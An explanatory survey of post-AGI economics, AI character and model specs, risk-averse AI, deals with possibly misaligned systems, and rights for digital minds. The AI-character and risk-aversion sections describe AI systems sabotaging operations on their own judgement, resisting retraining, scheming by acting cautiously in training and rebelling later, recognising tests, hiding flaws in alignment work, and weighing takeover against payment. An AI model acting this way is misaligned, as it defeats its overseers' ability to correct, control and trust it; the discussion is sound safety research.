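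Ownership is already much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale of inequality, Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or are in debt. Poorer people's wealth is often in houses, which would gain little from automation. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise income inequality to something like 0.95.

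The gap could then keep growing. The table shows two families over 30 years. One starts with $100,000 and the other with $1 million, and neither earns wages.

| | Poorer family | Richer family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 |
| Both earn 10% a year and reinvest half of it | $432,000 | $4.3 million | 10 |
| Both earn 10%; the poorer reinvests 20% of it, the richer 80% | $181,000 | $10.1 million | 56 |
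| As above, but the richer family earns 15% | $181,000 | $30 million | 165 |

Today, a family with nothing can catch up by working and saving, and a poor country can catch up by giving its workers better equipment. Trammell and Patel expect both ways to fail under full automation, so a family that starts with nothing would still have nothing after 30 years. They also expect rich investors to keep earning higher returns, because many fast-growing AI companies are private and ordinary savers can't buy their shares.

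The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the key question is how readily companies replace workers with equipment when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. Past estimates of how readily they do so can't settle the question for machines that don't exist yet. Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows fairly directly if machines can replace people in everything, so their critics mostly question whether machines can.

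### Would people still pay for human work?

Customers might want a person to do some jobs even if a machine could do them equally well. Alex Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this "relational" work. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he gave the example of a doctor who uses AI for paperwork, but whose patients will pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person. He also described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but the same amount for the AI-made one.

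Even a mild preference for human work could keep wages high. Trammell shows this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a formula for how much a person values *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human services:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much value as human services. But if labour (*L*) stays at 1 while capital (*K*) grows, each additional machine-made good soon becomes almost worthless. The share of their money that people spend on human services would rise from about 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

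Trammell doubts this will happen, because the formula assumes that nobody invents anything new. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and tents, and would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. If new inventions raise the maximum value of machine-made goods in proportion to their supply, a tenfold increase in that supply cuts the share of spending that goes to human services from about 9% to 1%.

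Services provided by people also take up customers' time. People might skip even a free concert if machines offered something much better to do that evening. Trammell concludes that demand for human work will probably slow the fall in workers' share of income without reversing it.

His examples make the long-run decline plausible, but they give little indication of how many decades it would take. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to predict it, since nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved in most jobs. He also said that around 1820 David Ricardo correctly predicted that machines would take over many jobs, but did not foresee the new jobs that replaced them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson is hopeful about demand for human-made content, though he admits this may be wishful thinking.

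Wages could also rise while workers' share of income fell. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write ten reports or cook two meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, so the person could spend the hour cooking a meal and trade it for up to five reports, instead of writing one. But the person needs a kitchen and ingredients, and may not be able to afford them if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. Companies might also find it too slow to include a person in work designed for AI.

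### The labour market in 2026

Call centres have had one of the clearest declines in employment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. In the middle-income countries it studied, about half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into better-paid technical and software roles. Automation replaced telephone operators in the United States between 1920 and 1940, and many of them also ended up in worse-paid work.

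The decline isn't visible everywhere. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, reaching 2 million workers. But most of that period came before the global peak, so the figure is little evidence of what happened in the past two years. Companies may also be moving work to cheaper countries while automating part of it.

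Young workers may be feeling the effects first. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, revised in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records covering several million workers a month. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name*, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was about half as large once they accounted for education, and they don't claim that AI caused it. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. This resembles the first stage of "pyramid replacement" in Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, where companies freeze entry-level hiring before laying off more senior staff.

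*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. Both results could be true if graduates who couldn't find work in occupations exposed to AI took other jobs.

Evidence on pay is also mixed. Edlich and Slok (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wages have grown more slowly since 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, with the largest losses among low earners and no detectable effect on employment. However, the job site Indeed found that advertised pay had risen 46% since 2021 in the occupations most exposed to AI and 25% in the least exposed (Vesti.bg, *AI може да не е взел работата ви*). Vesti.bg also reports that workers' share of US business output has fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, although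 nobody has shown that AI is responsible.

AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be rising much faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small and mixed effects on jobs, and expect most of the transition to come later.

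These figures can't test the predictions about full automation, because most employers still need people. Slow job losses may be harder to deal with politically than sudden ones. Imas told Patel that governments would probably treat a rapid rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points as an emergency, whereas people who gradually move into worse jobs may get little help.

### Is a small share of a huge economy enough?

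If full automation made the economy large enough, a small share of it could still make everyone rich. Suppose ordinary people's share of income falls from 60% to 1% while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their total income would still rise by two-thirds, from 60% to 100% of the original economy's income. For someone who mainly wants good health, a comfortable home and free time, this could be a wonderful result.

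A post-AGI economy would not guarantee that everyone could afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The second could happen if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, which might make food too expensive even if entertainment were almost free.

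Even people with plenty of money could lose political influence, because influence depends on what others can spend. Forethought calls such goods "contest goods" and includes legal services, marketing and weapons. In the example above, ordinary people have two-thirds more money for lawyers and political campaigns, but everyone else's resources have grown from 40 to 9,900. Ordinary people once had more than everyone else combined, and now have about a hundredth as much. High incomes would offer them little protection if those with more resources wanted to change the voting laws or take their land.

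### Sharing income and protecting influence

Most proposals deal with income, and some would also give people power. The table compares what each proposal would rely on if workers could no longer apply pressure by striking.

| Proposal | How it works | What it relies on without strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | The government takes more from larger fortunes and redistributes it | A government willing to tax its richest supporters, and few safe places to move capital |
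| Universal income | The government pays everyone a regular sum | Whoever controls the payments |
| Shared ownership | Everyone owns shares in companies and receives dividends | Courts that protect small shareholders |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state invests on the public's behalf | Politicians who can't use the fund to stay in power |
| Windfall clause | A company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits | Someone strong enough to enforce the promise |
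| Protected political rights | The constitution guarantees votes, fair courts and human control of major decisions | Officials, soldiers and AI systems that obey the constitution |

Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They think redistribution should be easier for a democracy after full automation, because it would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But owners could avoid the tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take less than a year. The tax would therefore need international agreement, and a country that refused to take part might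 attract so much capital that nobody could force it to join.

Owners can't avoid a tax on land and other natural resources by moving them abroad. But these resources currently account for only about 5% of income, so the tax could do little to reduce inequality.

Universal income would be simpler for recipients, but they would depend on whoever was in office, which Imas told Patel he worries about. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and phases out as people earn more, has the same weakness. Imas sees an advantage in "universal basic capital" because people would own their shares and would not need a politician's approval for each payment. But the government would have to decide which companies to buy shares in, and a portfolio of today's AI companies might miss the eventual winners. Owners could also sell too early, as many Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s.

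A windfall clause could provide money without a new tax. For example, a company that promised half of its annual profits above $1 trillion would pay $1 trillion on a profit of $3 trillion. Agreeing would cost the company little today, when such profits seem unlikely. But a company that became that rich might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

All these measures shift the problem from the economy to the state or the courts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when government protects people's income, people become more dependent on it just as it has less reason to serve them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

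Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that democracy can survive. They argue that political power may come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production, and that AI could give many people that ability. They don't want anyone to use it to threaten the rich, for example with a virus, but they hope societies can find a safer way to keep real power widely shared. The ability to cause destruction is a weak basis for democracy, because governments would have strong reasons to take dangerous technology away from the public, and AI could help them predict and suppress unrest.

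Directly protecting political rights addresses the problem most openly, but people still have to enforce a constitution. Ownership would help more if people's shares carried votes and couldn't be permanently sold. Rules for military and police AI would matter too, since a government could ignore both voters and shareholders if its forces obeyed it unconditionally. None of these protections is secure alone, but someone trying to remove them would have to defeat several institutions instead of cancelling one payment.

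Workers could most easily win such protections while employers and governments still need their work, and the labour figures for 2026 suggest that they mostly do. People may not notice in time that this need is shrinking, because their incomes could still be rising. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, alongside the usual wage figures.

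## What values and behaviour should AI systems be given?

A company or an army that replaces people with AI also replaces their judgement. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report it, which would very likely have triggered a counterattack, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1991 the commanders of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup against the government collapsed. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) argues that AI systems will sometimes face decisions as important as these.

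"Character" here means the stable dispositions that shape how a system behaves in ethically significant situations, such as how honest, obedient or altruistic it is. Character can come from the model itself or from the instructions and filters that a company puts around it. A system that rigidly follows a list of rules also has a character in this sense.

### Why character could matter so much

If the transition to AGI is fast, AI companies will in effect decide who gets hired for most of the world's future jobs. They can also choose from a much wider range of personalities than human applicants have. The same few models might advise presidents, draft laws and run whole organisations. Even small effects could add up. If 300 million people asked an AI system how to vote, and the way it answered changed one vote in a thousand, it would change 300,000 votes.

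An AI's character could also affect how likely AI takeover is and how well it turns out. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that developers may find it easier to give a system a general dislike of holding power than a precise goal. Developers could also aim for several separate safety traits, such as honesty and deference to people, so that if one fails, the result need not be a disaster. If AI took over anyway, some of the intended values might survive in it and make the resulting civilisation better. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill presents character as a means of influence that people already have but are failing to use.

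The main counterargument is that companies have little choice over what character they give their models. Customers want helpful systems and armies want systems that don't refuse orders, so competition may eliminate any other character. Users can also get around a model's character by splitting a forbidden task into harmless parts or by retraining the model.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the options, but reply that today's leading models already differ noticeably and that markets hardly affect behaviour in rare situations. A company loses almost no sales by making its model behave well in a constitutional crisis. This argument is good for ordinary customers but weaker for governments, because a leader who wants unconditional obedience may want it precisely for a crisis. Early choices may also persist through public expectations and training data.

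### Value-alignment and corrigibility

Value-alignment, as distinct from alignment in general, means giving an AI system good values of its own and having it act on them. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown, but it need not obey every instruction. It could refuse to design a bioweapon and still let its developers retrain it.

The case for corrigibility is that developers can give a system the wrong values and can't yet verify what it values, so they need to be able to change its values later. Corrigibility also leaves the largest decisions with people, who may reasonably want to make those decisions themselves even if an AI would choose better.

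The first argument for value-alignment is Tillman's worry about coup plotters, since a corrigible system behaves only as well as the people controlling it want it to. The second is that if a system with no good values of its own escaped control, nothing would steer it towards a good future.

The two aims conflict when people try to change a system that has better values than they do. Its developers would then want it to resist, but a system with terrible values might resist too, and give the same reasons. One compromise is to let AI refuse to help, but forbid it to deceive people, sabotage their work or prevent its own retraining. This limits the damage from a system with bad values, but it does not stop a wrongdoer who can retrain the system or use another one.

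Developers who want to give AI good values must also decide whether to specify the values or teach a method for improving them. Suppose a good future depends on twenty moral judgements, and a developer has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system that could find and fix four-fifths of the errors would raise the chance for each judgement to 99%, and for the whole list to about 82%. Teaching a good method of moral reflection therefore leaves more room for error than specifying a list, because the system can start from many sets of mistaken values and still end up with good ones.

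The calculation holds only if reflection corrects errors instead of adding them. Wei Dai's objection also applies here, since people disagree about what good reflection is. A system that reflects is also harder to predict. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a model with exemplary character that concludes a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. In their scenario, the president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

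Companies have a commercial reason to prefer predictable, conventional moral judgements, because these are easier to test and less likely to upset customers or governments. But conventional judgements also preserve the mistakes of their time. For example, an AI system trained on conventional opinion in 1700 would have accepted slavery.

### Hard cases

Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, describes scenarios in which people want several things from an AI system and can't have them all. He offers no solutions. The cases are useful for comparing three kinds of system:

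- An **obedient** system does what the person in charge tells it to do.
- A **law-following** system is loyal to that person only within the law. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse illegal orders, including those that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law.
- A **proactively prosocial** system also acts on its own initiative to benefit society. For example, an AI that manages a company's logistics might notice someone ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment in a suspicious pattern, and alert the authorities. MacAskill and Davidson support a limited version of this, as the title of an article on Forethought's website indicates: *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*.

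In one of Davidson's cases, General Rennick commands a corps of armoured vehicles and drones through an AI system that needs no human soldiers. He orders it to secure the Capitol and shows it a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. According to the memo, the deployment is legal under the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops inside the United States. The memo is authentic, but the AI considers the reasoning unsound. The AI doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of the general.

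MacAskill and Davidson describe another case, in which AI systems already run much of the police and the army's logistics and communications. The head of state gives an order that may be illegal, and the branches of government disagree about it. The order could be, for example, to keep parliament closed after a court has ruled that the constitution requires it to open.

Davidson also imagines a fully automated military in which thousands of officers each command a small part of the force. In the scenario, an AI system receives a lawful, verified order to let one person direct the entire force from a single terminal.

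| | Obedient | Law-following | Proactively prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| General with a legal memo | Sends the corps | Sends it if the memo is decisive; refuses if it relies on its own reading of the law | Refuses and warns Congress |
| Order to keep parliament closed | Keeps it closed | Obeys whichever authority its designers ranked highest | Chooses whatever seems least likely to concentrate power |
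| Single command terminal | Builds it | Builds it | Refuses, or insists on safeguards |

Obedient AI systems have the most obvious flaw, since anyone who commands them has an army that never refuses an order. But their behaviour is easy to predict, and an elected government can be sure that they will carry out its legitimate orders.

How the law-following system behaves depends on who decides what the law is. If it defers to official lawyers, plotters can appoint a lawyer who will approve their orders. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it can overrule a recognised legal authority, and it might refuse to defend the capital in a real insurrection. Designers could require confirmation from Congress or a court before it sends troops into the capital. That would stop Rennick, but it could dangerously delay the response to an attack. It would not settle a dispute between a court and a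 head of state unless everyone had already agreed which had the final say.

No legal rule stops the system from building the terminal, because the order is lawful. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that law-following AI can't prevent the use of loopholes, which are legal by definition. MacAskill and Davidson describe a similar gap, in which a general asks a law-following AI to build a regiment of AI systems that are loyal to him alone and able to break the law. The AI agrees, since nobody has forbidden it to create systems that don't share its limits.

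The prosocial system does best in all three cases if its judgement is good, but its mistakes can be much worse. Suppose it handles a million orders, ten of which are seriously wrong, and that it recognises 99% of the bad orders but mistakes one in a thousand acceptable orders for bad ones. It will object to about ten bad orders and a thousand acceptable ones, so about 99% of its objections will be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm if the system only asks for confirmation, but they can do serious harm if it resorts to sabotage or calls the police.

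This is a good reason to let AI refuse or ask questions more readily than it takes action against people. The prosocial system's response to the parliament case is also less neutral than it looks. Opening parliament would limit the head of state's power, but it might help the judges if they were part of a plot.

MacAskill and Davidson put more weight on preparation than on finding the ideal character for an AI. In their better version of the constitutional crisis, constitutional scholars, military leaders and both main parties have helped write the AI's rules, and developers have tested it in thousands of simulated crises. Each faction knows what the AI will do and accepted its rules before the crisis began. In the worse version, nobody knows what the AI will do, and that uncertainty encourages a struggle for power.

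### What developers have published

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation. Under this value, models should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what those people value.

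Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec's red lines and chain of command are essentially unchanged. Only the Spec itself can set the highest-level rules, which nobody using the model can override. Users can explicitly override other principles. OpenAI moved one principle, about controlling and reporting side effects, from the highest level to the user level. It also removed guidance to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake.

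Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks this difference has grown, if anything. But the approaches overlap. LawAI observes that companies' documents combine bright-line rules, such as a ban on seriously helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction, with descriptions of good character that nobody could turn into law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also tells Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its broader ethical judgement, at least for now.

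Neither approach settles what to do about General Rennick. Being faithful to human intent doesn't determine whether the general's intent or Congress's should count, and a virtuous officer would still have to decide whether to believe the memo. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them how to handle difficult cases.

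In *What should go in a model spec?*, published by Forethought, Tillman sorts the criteria for a good spec into four groups: behavioural usefulness, accountability and evaluability, coordination and common knowledge, and trainability and the psychology of language models. A rule can do well on one group and badly on another. "Act wisely" might produce good behaviour, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model had followed it. "Never send troops to the capital" is easy to check and widely understood, but it would prevent a government from defending itself.

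Developers have had little independent advice on these choices. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing and implementing specs, and identifies eight open problems.

### Testing whether models follow their specs

MacAskill and Moorhouse put independent evaluation of AI character first in their list of concrete projects because a model may not behave as its spec describes. Outside evaluators could test models on hard cases, compare the results with the published spec and show customers how companies differ.

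The evidence that character training works is still informal. MacAskill and Davidson have heard from alignment researchers that it helps models behave well in situations they were not trained on. That is encouraging, but a government couldn't use it to estimate how often a model would break its rules in an emergency.

Testing for rare failures takes many trials. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, evaluators can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand similar situations. This estimate may not hold for situations that differ from the tests. A reader of Davidson's article observed that a model could handle every ordinary case correctly and still be untested in a crisis where the legal authorities themselves are deceiving it. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in a real crisis.

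### Risk-averse AI

Since training may fail to produce the intended values, developers could also try to make AI systems less inclined to gamble on rebellion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training them so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. The authors suggest a formula for the value of having *w* dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

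Suppose an AI system with no money can take $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The sure payment is worth 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33 to it. The gamble is worth 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.32, so it takes the $40. A risk-neutral system would gamble, because the gamble pays $50 on average.

On this formula, nothing can be worth more than 1, not even the whole universe. If the system has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and failure would leave it with nothing, rebelling is worth about 0.5. If people offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise, a payment of $394 would make cooperating slightly better than rebelling. If it were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. A risk-neutral system would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

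Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, to allow for errors in training and because fairness may require it if AI systems have moral status. They also warn against making a system too risk-averse, since it might then choose a nearly certain chance to steal $10 over working for a larger but less certain wage.

The scheme fails if the system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it puts the chance of a successful takeover at 60% and the chance of payment at 51%, no offer is large enough. The proposal therefore targets systems that are powerful but not yet confident of winning. These systems could help people align later ones.

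A more basic worry is that a system trained on small bets may behave differently when it could take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tested whether risk aversion carries over to unfamiliar situations. Thornley and MacAskill report that it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, from low stakes to astronomically high ones. This is better evidence than a theoretical argument, but researchers can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over. A scheming model could also make cautious choices during training and rebel later.

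Risk aversion could make even a well-meaning system behave badly. A risk-averse system that cared only about human welfare might refuse an order that would almost certainly help people greatly if the order also slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to end humanity to rule out a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, and think it fits better with systems that follow instructions within limits.

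### Deals with systems that may be misaligned

A misaligned system that expects nothing from people has little to lose by rebelling. A deal changes this by giving it resources to use for its own aims, within safe limits. In return, the system could admit that its aims differ from those its developers intended, which would let people study it and take precautions. It could also agree to find security flaws, monitor other systems or do alignment research.

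It is hard to pay an AI for alignment research, because a misaligned system could submit work that looks good but contains a hidden flaw. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing parts of the work, having a different AI criticise it, or delaying payment until people can judge it. If payment is five years away and the system discounts future money by 10% a year, the $394 offer has to rise to about $633.

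The system must also believe the offer. This is difficult because its developers control almost everything it sees, and people often make fake offers to test models. Companies could start by building a public record of paying what they promise. They could reserve one channel for genuine offers and never use it for tests. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems, or the law could let the systems own property and sign contracts.

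A risk-averse AI system would prefer a reliable employer to a stranger who promised far more but was less likely to pay. But a government or company with a good record of paying could buy the system's help for harmful purposes as easily as for safe ones. So even if payment can make rebellion less attractive, the system still needs rules about what it may do for the people who pay it.

### Who is entitled to choose?

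The strongest objection to all these proposals is that a few companies are choosing the character of systems that more than a billion people use, without clear authority to do so. A Lawfare article points out that, unlike legal constitutions, AI constitutions have not been through a democratic process showing that the people they affect consent to them. The objection therefore applies even to a company with excellent values.

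Giving the choice to governments raises a similar problem. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years, and asks whom this workforce should answer to. He thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have refused to buy from Anthropic, since a military shouldn't depend on a supplier that can cut it off. But he objects to the government threatening to destroy a company for refusing its terms. If either side had complete control, it could decide alone which orders the AI would refuse.

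Users could choose their AI systems' values and behaviour, and MacAskill and Davidson think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. In their example of how this could go wrong, Mormons use a system called JosephAI to help them keep their faith. One version helps people understand and live by their religion while still telling them about other views, and another encourages them to drop friends who disagree. Some believers might freely choose the second version, and respecting that choice could make it harder for them to change their minds later.

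MacAskill and Davidson propose "compromise alignment", in which developers look for rules that a broad coalition of powerful groups can accept and verify. This could make the rules fairer and also prevent conflict. If a company in one country writes a constitution requiring its AI to resist authoritarianism, a rival government may see the AI as a weapon, however good the principle is. Each country would have less reason to fear an attack if they negotiated the rules together and could both check them.

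Powerful governments and companies could reach a compromise without the consent of everyone affected. They might easily agree on rules that protect them from each other but do little for poorer countries or political minorities. Citizens' assemblies and public consultations could give these groups a say, although they would be too slow to settle every detail of a model's behaviour. They would be most useful for the few rules that matter in a crisis, such as whose orders a military system must refuse. People are more likely to agree on those rules before they know who will be giving the orders.

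## What should the law say about digital minds and resources in space?

Almost no law covers how people should treat AI systems, and little covers who may own resources beyond Earth. Writing for Forethought in 2025, MacAskill argued that early decisions on both could shape most of what ever happens. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital minds can multiply faster than people, use less energy and travel between stars more easily. Almost all the resources they could ever use are outside the solar system.

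### Welfare, property and votes

A corporation can own property and sue people, but it can't vote, and nobody worries about its suffering. Legislatures could likewise give digital minds some rights and not others. Most of the examples in the table come from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

| Kind of right | Examples | Main reason to grant it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Protection from torture; the option to be switched off | Some systems may be able to suffer | Could restrict useful methods of testing and aligning AI |
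| Economic | Wages, property, contracts, suing people who cause harm | Systems that can earn what they want have less reason to rebel | Systems could accumulate wealth and influence |
| Political | Votes, seats in parliament | Laws would affect beings with no say in them | Power could go to whoever makes the most copies |

Welfare protections are the easiest to justify in principle, but nobody knows which systems need them. Scientists don't agree on what makes a being conscious, and AI companies have reasons to distort the evidence. Many customers want companions with feelings and memories, so companies will build systems that seem to have them. But a company that owns its AI systems would not want them to demand rights, and could train them to deny being sentient or to enjoy serving. An AI's claims about its own feelings are therefore weak evidence either way.

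Even a complete science of consciousness would leave some legal questions open. A digital mind can split into copies that develop differently, and its owner can restore it from a backup. Deleting one of a thousand copies might be as serious as killing a person, or closer to making someone forget an afternoon. If all thousand are nearly identical and in pain, a court would have to decide whether their pain is a thousand times as bad as one copy's.

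### Voters who can copy themselves

Democracies can give each adult one vote partly because nobody can create adults at will. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to the beings that copied themselves fastest. If a country with 100 million human voters gave every running copy of a digital mind a vote, a single mind that doubled its number of copies every day would outvote all the humans after 27 days.

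Other rules have problems of their own:

- **One vote per model.** Copies with different memories and interests would have to share a vote, and a developer could gain votes by releasing many slightly different models.
- **Divided votes.** A mind that made 1,000 copies would leave each with a thousandth of a vote. This removes the reward for copying. But human children each get a full vote when they grow up, however many siblings they have, so the copies could complain of unequal treatment.
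- **Reserved seats.** Digital voters could elect a fixed 10% of parliament. Humans would keep their majority, but the fastest copiers would still win the reserved seats.

Dividing votes deals best with copying, but someone would still choose each new digital mind's preferences, so a party with enough computers could create supporters instead of persuading people. Uploads, which are digital copies of human minds, are even harder to deal with, because a woman who uploads her mind would expect to keep her vote and could then copy herself.

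### Property rights as a safety measure

The best-known case for giving AI systems economic rights is more about human safety than AI welfare. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and a misaligned AGI would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by disabling the other first, although both would lose from the conflict. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed would do little to change these incentives. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. Both sides could then gain from many small trades over a long period, which would give them a reason to stay at peace.

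Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, and that success would be worth 60 units to it and failure nothing. Rebelling is then worth 30 units on average. If the system can't own anything, peaceful work is worth nothing to it, and it would rebel even with a 1% chance of success. If it can keep wages worth 5 units a year and trusts the courts to protect them, working for more than six years is better for it than rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay AI systems relies on similar reasoning, but a legal right to own property would not depend on one company keeping its promise.

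The same rights could also make people more likely to lose control. An AI system with a bank account could rent computers, hire staff and pay lobbyists, which would put it in a stronger position if it attempted a takeover. People could lose influence even if no AI system planned one. AI systems don't need food or pensions, so they could reinvest nearly everything they earn. If they owned 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%, they would own half of all wealth after about 34 years.

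Also, trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. Early AGI systems might depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, but later ones might not. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore most convincing for the period when AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous but still need people. A government could reduce the danger by limiting how much AI systems may own, or by barring them from owning data centres and weapons factories, but such limits would also leave the systems with less to lose by rebelling.

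### Granting too much or too little

If digital minds can suffer and the law ignores them, the harm could be enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation these minds could face to that of factory-farmed chickens, which are bred for rapid growth and have no say in how they live. If digital minds can't suffer and have no interests, but the law protects them anyway, people could give up money and power for nobody's benefit.

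MacAskill thinks society is more likely to grant digital minds too little than too much, because people have a poor record of compassion for beings unlike themselves and companies will profit from owning AI. He also worries that people who benefit from this ownership won't want to give it up later, even if the evidence changes.

Some decisions about AI rights are easier to reverse than others. If a government banned distressing experiments on AI systems and later learned that the systems felt nothing, it could lift the ban and would have lost only some research. But it could not easily take the vote away from AI systems that had become a majority of voters. This is a good reason to start with welfare protections that require little sacrifice, to try economic rights on a small scale, and to delay voting rights until someone has found a rule that nobody can exploit by copying AI systems. MacAskill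 would make any early decision on AI rights explicitly temporary.

### What companies and legislatures have done

Anthropic has probably done more for AI welfare than any other leading AI company. MacAskill wanted other companies to follow its example by creating jobs focused on the issue. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. These measures cost little, and Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, argued the same year that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious.

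Some legislatures have acted to rule out rights for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024 that also covers animals, plants and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from marrying. By contrast, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take this up.

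A ban on legal personhood doesn't have to prevent welfare protection, since animals aren't legal persons and laws against cruelty still protect them. The ban is a much greater obstacle to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because a system that isn't a legal person normally can't own property or sign a contract.

### What is at stake in space

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that used even a small part of it could have an economy far larger than Earth's whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used its military technology to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and is still powerful largely because of that land. In space, the country or company that leads might dominate everyone else without attacking them or making them poorer.

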